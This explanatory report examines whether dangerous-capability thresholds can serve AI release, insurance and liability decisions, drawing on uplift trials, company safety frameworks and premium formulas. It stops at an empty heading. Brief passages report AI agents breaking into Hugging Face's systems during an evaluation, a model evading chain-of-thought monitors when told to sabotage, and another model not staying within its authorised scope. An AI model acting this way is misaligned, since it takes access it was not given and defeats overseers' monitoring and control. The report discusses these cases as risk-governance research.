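# Whether one dangerous-capability threshold can serve AI release, insurance and liability decisions

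## What a dangerous-capability threshold is and which decisions might use it

A dangerous-capability threshold is a stated level of ability in an AI model at which some consequence follows. The ability is usually one that could help people cause very large harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer networks. When a model reaches the threshold, its developer must usually add safeguards, such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security. AI companies wrote these thresholds to govern their own releases. Insurers and courts also have to make decisions about dangerous models, and the thresholds are an obvious choice for them to borrow because they are already defined and come with tests.

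A laboratory trial from summer 2025 is an example of the evidence they would use. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work, without guidance, through five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the text-producing models behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial measured uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with a stated alternative, here the internet alone.

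The models did not visibly help people complete the core of the procedure. Of the 77 people with the models, 4 finished (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). In one task, growing cells in culture, 68.8% of the LLM group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance by the usual standard (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant, but this comparison is weaker because it excludes people who dropped out.

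If the gain in cell culture is real, the models help novices with one part of a weapons-related task but, as far as anyone can tell, not with the whole task. A developer has to decide whether to release such a model and with which safeguards, and an insurer has to decide whether to cover the developer. If somebody later uses the model in an attack, a court has to decide whether the developer must pay the victims.

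Results of this kind also age quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In the DNA assembly task, the original coding counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right fragments. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used both the right fragments and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those 29 succeeded. Bad advice from the models, as well as the participants' lack of practice, may therefore explain part of the failure. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so an insurer or a court dealing with a newer model could not safely rely on the 2025 figures.

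### Capability, risk and compute thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish three kinds of line that a developer or regulator can draw.

A compute threshold is a set amount of computation used in training a model. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk. Developers can easily measure training compute and can forecast it before training ends. But it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

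A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm, regardless of the model's capabilities. For example, it might require that the chance of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage rise by no more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries also use risk thresholds. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

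A capability threshold lies between the two. It is a preset level of what a model can do, or what people can do with it, that triggers further safety measures.

Koessler and colleagues regard risk thresholds as the better-founded kind because they refer directly to the harm that society wants to avoid. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of advanced AI reliably. Developers can test a model's abilities before release, and those abilities are more closely connected to harm than training compute is. They therefore recommend that companies first set risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

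Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that developers of the most advanced models still mostly express acceptable risk through capability thresholds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the resulting company policies as built on "if-then commitments", which specify a response if a model reaches a predefined capability. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect its likelihood, which also depends on who wants to do harm and what defences are in place.

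A simple formula makes the omission visible. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write the expected yearly harm from one type of attack as

$$E[H] = N \times P \times h$$

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *h* the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the value of this product with AI minus its value without. Take some invented numbers: ten groups a year attempt an attack, each has a 1% chance of success, and a success costs $1 billion. Expected harm is $100 million a year, and a model that doubles the chance of success adds another $100 million. If only one group a year makes the attempt, the same model, with the same test results, adds $10 million. A capability test bears mainly on *P*. It gives no count of would-be attackers.

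Anterola and colleagues could fill in the formula for cyberattacks, though largely with illustrative values of their own. They judged the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Capability is still the usual measure for biological weapons because there is no usable alternative.

### The four parts of a threshold

Any capability threshold has four parts, and people who say "the threshold" may mean only one of them. The examples below show how a threshold could be built around a trial like the one in 2025.

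| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability named | What the model must be able to do, or help someone do | Help a novice complete the steps for building a virus |
| Test | How anyone finds out | An eight-week laboratory trial against the internet alone |
| Cut-off | The point on the measured scale at which the decision changes | Twice the completion rate of the internet group |
| Consequence | What follows from crossing | The developer adds safeguards before release |

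Small changes in how a threshold describes an ability can change whether a model crosses it. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a study led by Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks. The team first defined who counted as a non-expert, which for biology meant someone with at least one relevant college course but no completed degree in the field, and set the scale of attack at 100 casualties or more. By one measure, expert-level instructions appeared across the domains, but material uplift over public tools appeared only in the radiological one. A threshold worded as "gives expert-level instructions" would therefore classify the same model differently from one worded as "materially improves a non-expert's plan."

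The test can take place in a laboratory or on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with science backgrounds and some programming experience worked on coding and other computer-based tasks. These tasks don't measure whether a person can do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

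Measured uplift also depends on what a model is compared with. In its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, a rival model, in a small planning exercise with no laboratory work. This comparison helps show what Beam's release would add when Kimi K3 is already available, which differs from Beam's uplift over the internet. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help, but the evidence is weak because the sample was small, with one marked outlier, and no result was statistically significant.

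The 2025 trial's results could put the models above or below the threshold, depending on the cut-off. The models would fall below it if the rule required a statistically significant difference in completing the core procedure. Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks after the fact. They estimated that the models multiply a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the models help at all. The same models would therefore be above the threshold if the rule required only that help be more likely than not.

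Two institutions can therefore claim to use the same threshold even if they have very little in common. A developer and an insurer might both worry about AI helping novices work with viruses, but use different tests for it. They might also read the same trial report but set their thresholds at different points on its scale. If they shared a threshold completely, crossing it would trigger new safeguards, a change in insurance cover and a change in the developer's legal position all at once.

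Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum threshold for developers, with a shared way of measuring it, and would let each company set a stricter one. They think this is needed because companies' thresholds for similar harms do not match. The same capability can cross OpenAI's threshold for cyberattacks but not Google DeepMind's. Whether release, insurance and liability decisions can share a threshold has to be asked separately about the capability, the test, the cut-off and the consequence of crossing it, and the answers may well differ.

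### Model, system, deployment and incident

A threshold also has to apply to something specific, and in everyday use "the AI" can mean several things. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents and found the boundary between model and system unclear in many of them. They propose defining a model as its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and its architecture, and a system as the model plus other components, including an interface through which people use it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives content filters as another example of such a component.

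The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity group SecureBio, covers several variants of one OpenAI model that shared a trained core but had different safeguards. An early variant without the system's biological filters rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. An updated variant that OpenAI supplied later refused all of them, as did the variants with full production safeguards. A threshold for the model's ability would treat these variants alike, but a threshold for the system's behaviour might not. The 2025 laboratory trial is evidence about model ability rather than system behaviour, because its participants used LLMs with the safety classifiers switched off.

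A deployment is the release of a model or system to particular users on particular terms. A company may offer access to vetted customers, open the service to the public or publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Anterola and colleagues represent these choices with a multiplier on expected harm. They set it at 1 for public access through the developer's own service, below 1 for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open weights to reflect a loss of control. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra explains that developers of open-weight models cannot enforce safety controls after release, and that her team found the built-in safeguards cheap and easy to remove.

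The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could lead to such harm a "hazard". A model can cross a capability threshold without any incident occurring, and incidents can involve models far below the threshold.

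A developer deciding on release assesses a model together with the system and deployment it has planned. An insurer covers a company's activities over a period and pays for incidents that arise from them. A court starts from one incident and traces its causes, and it may look beyond the model. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese criminal case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the system's developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components added at the system level had drawn out the behaviour.

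### Release, insurance and liability

The release decision comes before any harm and is meant to protect the public, including people who will never use the model. The developer usually makes it, sometimes under government rules. Besides simply releasing or withholding the model, the developer can delay release, restrict access or add safeguards. Because the harm could be catastrophic and the evidence is incomplete, a developer may reasonably act on a suspicion it could not prove.

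Insurers also decide before any harm occurs, but they take on the risk in return for a premium. Over many policies, the premiums have to cover the claims and the insurer's costs. Insurers can also control what they might owe through exclusions, which remove a kind of loss from cover, such as all losses from biological attacks, and policy limits, which cap what the insurer will pay under a policy. An insurer can therefore cover a developer whose model is dangerous, if the premium is high enough and the limit low enough, and, if it cannot work out a price, can turn away a developer whose model is probably harmless. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) describes the risks of the most advanced AI as new, potentially catastrophic and poorly characterised, and reports that some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harms altogether.

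Liability decisions come after a harm and determine whether a particular party must pay for another's loss. Under negligence, the defendant pays if its failure to take reasonable care caused the harm. Under strict liability, the injured party does not have to prove carelessness. What counts as reasonable care in AI is unsettled, and Brundage and colleagues warn that companies adopting AI may make decisions under uncertainty that a court later judges negligent. A developer's own threshold could become evidence of whether it took reasonable care, for example if it knew that its model had crossed the threshold and released it without the safeguards it had promised.

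Under either rule, the injured party generally also has to show causation, a sufficient link between what the defendant did and the harm. A capability test offers less help with this. Guerra points out in the RAND interview that information from a model is one small step toward a biological attack, and the attacker still has to obtain materials, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it. A study can show that novices do somewhat better on average with a model, but the court has to decide whether the model made a difference for one attacker, who may have learned the same thing from a textbook.

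## How developers set and test thresholds for release

The leading developers have worked out their procedures for release decisions in some detail and publish them in documents usually called frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. In outline, a company describes how a model could contribute to a catastrophe and picks the level of capability at which that becomes a serious concern. It then tests whether the model has reached that level, adds safeguards and decides whether to release it.

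OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is detailed enough to show each step in setting and testing a release threshold. OpenAI published version 2 in April 2025 and was still using its definitions when it assessed the GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026.

### The steps at OpenAI

The procedure starts with a threat model, which is an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm by numbers of casualties or dollars of damage, and it tracks an ability closely only if the risk meets five conditions. There must be a plausible causal path from the model to the harm, and the company must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, new in the sense that people could not have brought it about in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

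Three areas meet all five conditions: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. Nuclear weapons don't, partly because OpenAI cannot fully study them without classified information. An ability can therefore lack a threshold for reasons unrelated to the damage it might do. Threat models also depend on the company foreseeing how people might misuse its models. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse of the most advanced models as immature, and report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

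OpenAI defines two levels for each area. High means the model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or can carry out the whole engineering process for a biological threat without human help once someone connects it to the equipment.

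In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

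The evaluations are meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. Testers use a version that almost never refuses requests, the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, which are programs that let a model use tools and work through a task in stages. Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and for each test OpenAI sets in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a capability level. If the results leave doubt, the company can order slower investigations such as laboratory studies, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, or tests by outside organisations. OpenAI treats the results of any one round of testing as a lower bound on the model's ability, because better scaffolds may later get more from it.

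The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. A score above the preset mark is not enough on its own to show that a model has crossed the level. The group weighs all the evidence, including how well the tests were designed, and concludes that the model has crossed the level, that it has not, or that more investigation is needed. OpenAI has written down the ability that defines the level and what happens when a model reaches it, but the group judges whether a model has done so.

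If the model has crossed a level, staff prepare a report on safeguards. They list how severe harm could occur in the planned deployment, the safeguards against each kind of harm, the evidence that the safeguards work, and the remaining risk. They consider malicious users separately from a misaligned model, which causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions. For malicious users, OpenAI could argue, for example, that the model reliably refuses to help them, that monitoring would catch misuse in time, or that only trusted people have access.

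The Safety Advisory Group then recommends deployment, asks for more tests of the safeguards or proposes different conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, and a committee of the board oversees it. The standard throughout is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI does not quantify.

A High finding thus leads to a release with stronger safeguards. Critical models need safeguards during development as well, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In version 2, OpenAI also promised to halt further development of a Critical model, though only until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which is the closest the framework comes to a ban.

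### Levels at other companies

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepMind's level for cyberattacks alongside those of other companies. The selection below shows how differently the companies describe roughly the same worry.

| Company and level | Whom the model helps | What it must do | Compared with |
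|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | Remove bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations | Existing bottlenecks |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Not stated | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated |
| Amazon, Critical | A moderately skilled attacker | Help discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | Other public research and tools |
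| Microsoft, High | An attacker of low to medium skill | Help create and carry out highly disruptive attacks | Not stated |
| Magic, Critical (one of several tests) | A malicious expert | Cut the cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure at least tenfold | The cost without the model |

Google DeepMind's level includes expected harm, so it is partly a risk threshold. Anyone applying it must judge how many attackers there are and how much damage they could do. OpenAI's High level, by contrast, can in principle be assessed from the model's abilities and the state of the targets. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and then works out which abilities would make them possible. Some developers, including Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, had no cyber threshold when Jackson and colleagues made their comparison.

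Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and now separates help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) from help with novel ones (CB-2). In June 2026 it published a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but had not crossed CB-2. A model judged to be below CB-2 may therefore still help dangerous people.

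The rewrite also weakened the link between thresholds and pausing development. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

### Precautionary designation

Tests often don't show conclusively whether a model has reached a capability level. In several such cases, OpenAI has treated the model as though it had, a practice known as precautionary designation. In July 2025 it applied its High safeguards for biology and chemistry to ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice in the way the High level describes. In February 2026 the coding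 model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again because the company could not rule out that it had reached that level. The release led to a dispute under California law.

When OpenAI applies such a label, it says that testing has not ruled out that the model is at the High level, and it commits to safeguarding the model as if it were. It does not claim that the model can do what the level describes, or even that it probably can, and it gives no estimate of the chance of harm. A model with a one-in-ten chance of being at the High level could carry the same label as one with a nine-in-ten chance.

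The label also depends on the quality of the tests. If two companies are equally cautious, the one with cruder tests will designate more models because it can rule out less, even if the models are identical. A less cautious company with the same crude tests might report that it found no evidence of dangerous ability and designate none.

This imprecision is tolerable for a release decision. Safeguards take time to build, and a company that waited for proof could have a dangerous model before it had any way to contain it. OpenAI had adopted this reasoning for its cyber models before GPT-5.3-Codex appeared. In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said it was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High. This was weaker than a precautionary designation because it was an assumption about future models, with no test result behind it.

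In the same post, OpenAI described the High level in different words from its framework, as covering models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. Both of the framework's examples involve automation, so a model that advises human intruders but automates nothing fits the post's description more easily. Anyone who borrows the term "High" would need to know which description OpenAI had applied.

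### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI moved from a precautionary designation for Astra to a positive finding in less than a month. It made the precautionary designation on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after expert assessments and several days of internal tests led it to conclude that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI restricted the model's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of the model's parameters and began monitoring every use in which Astra acted as an agent. It also paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new controls.

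OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, described further measures. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and it was still holding back its largest planned run. OpenAI attributed the slowdown partly to Astra's possible Critical status and partly to an incident in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber evaluation. It estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

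OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September and set out the evidence in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this set than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test.

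Experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web page file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. These are strong results, but the definition refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI's framework leaves the company to judge how far the results generalise.

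OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, with restrictions on what people could do with it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to give more defenders access later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In one set of tests, the public version refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran monitors that could stop suspicious activity, and warned that they would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

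"Critical" thus described what the model could do with the right tools and access, while most customers received a system that blocked access to much of that ability. How well the system blocks it depends partly on monitors that read the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. OpenAI reported that Astra had more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor did, and could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers instructed it to carry out sabotage. OpenAI added that these findings came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was otherwise more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security restrictions.

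The case also tested OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level. Version 2 of the framework set no standard for safeguards at that level, and OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique of version 2, had objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. When Astra arrived, OpenAI announced its controls in posts and promised to revise the framework later. It delayed parts of development but continued smaller-scale work, and it restarted the large training run on 28 August, four days before it confirmed the Critical finding. OpenAI may well have met the purpose of its promise, but outsiders had no written Critical standard to check this against.

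Later in the year OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, explains that the company holds back such models when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI did so because the model did not stay reliably within its authorised scope. The obstacle was the model's behaviour rather than its capability level, since Astra had already reached the highest level in the framework and OpenAI had released it.

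By November, OpenAI required one safety review before a model moved from research to employee use and another before its release to customers. It had also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system's risk is acceptable. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, the company has proposed that all leading developers show adequate safeguards at each of a series of common thresholds, beginning with how well people can monitor a model. The summary does not specify where the thresholds would lie.

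### Starting from acceptable risk

Koessler and colleagues recommend starting with a figure for acceptable risk and deriving capability levels from it, but none of these companies does this. A company that did would need a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to a harm. It would use the model to look for the capability at which risk would exceed the acceptable limit, and for the safeguards that would bring the risk back below it. That capability would become the threshold, and a model that reached it would need those safeguards.

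The formula for expected harm in the previous section shows what this involves. Suppose that society will accept at most *R* of additional harm a year from one type of attack. With *N* attempts a year and harm *h* from each success, the largest acceptable increase in the chance of success is

$$\Delta P_{\max} = \frac{R}{N \times h}$$

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the limit is $20 million, attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes $1 billion of harm. AI may then raise the chance of success by at most 0.2 percentage points. If the chance was 1% without AI, the cut-off is 1.2%, or 1.2 times the original chance. With only one attempt a year, the same limit allows a rise of 2 percentage points, so the cut-off is 3%, or three times the original chance. Uncertainty about the number of attempts can therefore move the capability threshold from a model that helps slightly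 to one that triples the chance of success.

Koessler and colleagues still see advantages in a stated limit on harm. It could bring company decisions closer to what the public will tolerate and help developers spend effort consistently across risks. It would also make it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable because it already wants to release the model. And it does not commit anyone to a particular safeguard that may soon be out of date.

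Koessler and colleagues also raise serious objections to their own proposal. Risk estimates are uncertain, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce low estimates. AI is also a general-purpose technology with harmful and beneficial uses, and setting any limit involves contested choices about how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count and how to handle uncertainty. For these reasons, they would not let a risk threshold alone determine whether a model is released or where a capability threshold is set, though they would allow it more influence if the estimates improve. They would also prefer regulators to define the limits because they see them as the most legitimate bodies to do so.

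The objection about incentives also applies to capability thresholds, since the company that wants to release a model runs most of the tests and judges the results. With an explicit risk estimate, outsiders can at least dispute the assumptions. The objection about uncertainty is harder to answer, and it is a good reason to keep risk estimates advisory for now.

### What outside assessments have found

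*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a study done for SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. The researchers scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and recorded quotations and reasons for all 780 scores. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

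Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, which is the most risk that a company will accept. The criteria call for a stated probability and severity of harm, and for paired measurements, so that when an indicator of risk reaches one value, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another. Stelling and colleagues found thresholds that relied instead on words such as "severe" and "acceptable", without measurable conditions. Most companies also used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development.

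Part of the problem is probably technical. Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best practices found across the 12 companies. It would score 75% in governance, which includes audits and who makes decisions, but only 39% in risk analysis and evaluation. Companies can copy governance from older industries, but nobody has yet developed equally good methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI.

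Stelling and colleagues based the percentages on what companies had written, which may differ from what they do, and assessed whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was. The scoring involved subjective judgement, and the criteria follow a framework that Siméon Campos, one of the authors, had helped to propose. The assessment also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. These doubts apply less to the finding on risk tolerance than to the overall ranking, because a reader can check whether a framework states a probability of harm.

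Jackson and colleagues similarly conclude that many cyber thresholds rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios and are weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. They want thresholds to be quantitative even where the numbers are uncertain, and propose using a Bayesian network, a model that links many uncertain factors by probabilities and updates its estimates as evidence arrives. In their phishing example, the network could combine the quality of AI-written messages, the volume of attacks and the strength of defences. They do not propose a definitive threshold.

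The companies also measure added risk against different baselines. OpenAI compares help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, and help with AI research to its own researchers' output in 2024. Amazon compares help with cyberattacks to other publicly available research and tools, which improve every year. The choice of baseline can determine whether a model reaches the threshold. If each new model raises an attacker's chance of success by 20% over the previous one, and the threshold is a 50% increase, no model will reach it when compared with its predecessor. The third model will reach it when compared with a fixed starting point, because the total increase by then is about 73%.

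Baselines can affect the safeguards too. If OpenAI can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may reduce its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Stelling and colleagues warn that standards could fall across the industry when several companies measure risk against their competitors. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it can reduce its requirements in response to a rival, but the least careful company still influences them.

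Developers have reasons for avoiding numerical thresholds. OpenAI regards its automated tests as proxies for dangerous ability and wants to be able to discount a score from a poor test. It presents its list of possible safeguards as illustrative because the right ones depend on the deployment. Stelling and colleagues accept that this kind of discretion may be pragmatic while the science is uncertain. The Astra evaluation supports the developers' reluctance to use test scores as thresholds. If OpenAI had defined Critical as a certain score on ExploitBench, the threshold would have depended on a test that OpenAI no longer fully trusted by the time the model reached 100%.

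That is a good argument against tying a threshold to one test, but a weaker one against stating any quantity. Magic's threshold of a tenfold reduction in cost can still apply if the test changes, although somebody has to measure what it costs an expert to find a zero-day with and without the model.

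## What insurers need to know before they cover AI losses

An insurer could learn from OpenAI's finding on Astra that the model, with the right tools, can break into well-defended systems. To set a premium, the insurer would also have to estimate how often a customer's use of the model will go wrong, what each failure will cost and how many other customers might claim for the same reason.

Most buyers of AI insurance are likely to be businesses that use models or build products on them, and their typical losses come from mistakes such as wrong advice or leaked data. The few companies that develop the most advanced models also need cover, and their worst losses could come from the dangerous capabilities that thresholds describe. Insurers have made some progress on covering businesses' mistakes but very little on covering developers' catastrophic losses.

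### The premium formula

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out a formula for pricing cover for AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells AI insurance and maintains AIUC-1, a safety standard for AI agents. Many of his co-authors work for insurers or brokers, and a few for AI developers. They have an interest in a larger market for AI insurance, which is a reason for caution about their forecasts of one. The formula itself is close to ordinary insurance practice:

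$$\text{Premium} = \frac{\text{severity} \times \text{probability} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{system} \times \text{sector} \times \text{accumulation loading}}{1 - \text{profit margin}}$$

Severity is the cost of one failure. Insurers can estimate it from past AI incidents or from similar human mistakes, since bad financial advice can cost a client as much whether it comes from a person or a chatbot. They can also use red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find the worst thing they can make it do.

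Probability is the chance of failure each time someone uses the system. Insurers normally estimate this from past claims, but AI changes too quickly for old claims to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues would supplement claims data with performance evaluations, which run the system on the kind of work it will do and count the failures. Insurers already do something similar. They often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by the Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

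Exposure is how much the AI is used. Insurers often estimate it from a company's revenue, which is a poor guide because two companies of the same size may use AI very differently. Trout and colleagues would prefer to count calls to the model.

The next two terms adjust the price for the system and the sector. An agent that carries out trades is riskier than one that only recommends them, and an error in financial services usually costs more than one in retail stock control. Safeguards should lower the price, as they do in cyber insurance, where companies with excellent security can get discounts of up to 25%.

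The loading for accumulation risk is an extra charge for the chance that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Finally, the insurer divides the result by one minus its profit margin, which makes profit a fixed share of the premium. With a 20% margin, $100 of expected losses and loadings becomes a premium of $125. The formula has no separate term for the insurer's running costs, so they would have to come out of the margin.

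Knowing a model's dangerous capabilities can help an insurer estimate some of these terms, but not exposure or sector. It helps with severity, because an agent that can break into computer networks could do more damage if an attacker took control of it. It also helps with the probability of a claim for deliberate misuse, although the insurer would still need to know how many people are likely to try. The system term depends on safeguards and access as well as ability, as the restrictions on Astra's public version illustrate.

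Dangerous capabilities probably matter most to the accumulation loading. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Trout and colleagues use it as an example of a release that can change everyone's risk without any malfunction. A hospital that has never used AI could suffer more cyberattacks if criminals gain access to such a model. A cyber insurer might therefore respond to a new Critical model by reviewing its whole portfolio rather than raising one policyholder's premium.

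### One model in two deployments

Trout and colleagues compare an agent that trades for a brokerage with one that summarises internal documents for a law firm. They point out that the two could have the same model and safeguards but differ enormously in the chance and size of a claim. The table gives invented figures for a similar pair.

| | Brokerage agent | Document summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Capability level of the model | Same | Same |
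| Uses a year | 2,000,000 actions | 200,000 documents |
| Failure rate | 1 per million | 1 per million |
| Expected failures a year | 2 | 0.2 |
| Loss per failure | $500,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

With the system and sector terms at 1, an accumulation loading of 1.2 and a profit margin of 20%, the brokerage pays $1.5 million and the law firm $15,000. In practice the gap would be wider, because the brokerage's agent acts on its own and its sector is riskier.

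An insurer that priced by capability level would have to charge both customers the same. If it charged the average, $757,500, the law firm would refuse to buy and the brokerage would get a bargain. The insurer would soon have only brokerages as customers and lose money on them. Insurers call this adverse selection, and Trout and colleagues consider it a serious danger for AI cover because customers know much more about their own systems than insurers do.

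A more capable model can also fail less often and still raise the expected loss, because each failure may cost more. Suppose the brokerage buys a model that makes half as many mistakes, then trusts it with trades ten times as large. It can now expect one failure a year instead of two, but that failure costs $5 million instead of $500,000. The expected annual loss rises from $1 million to $5 million.

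Something similar may be happening across the industry. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared public incident reports with estimates of AI use, and found that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% between 2023 and 2025. Trout and colleagues consider the data too noisy to support strong conclusions about this fall. Meanwhile, the most serious claims grew, from one over a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

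### Where insurers draw lines

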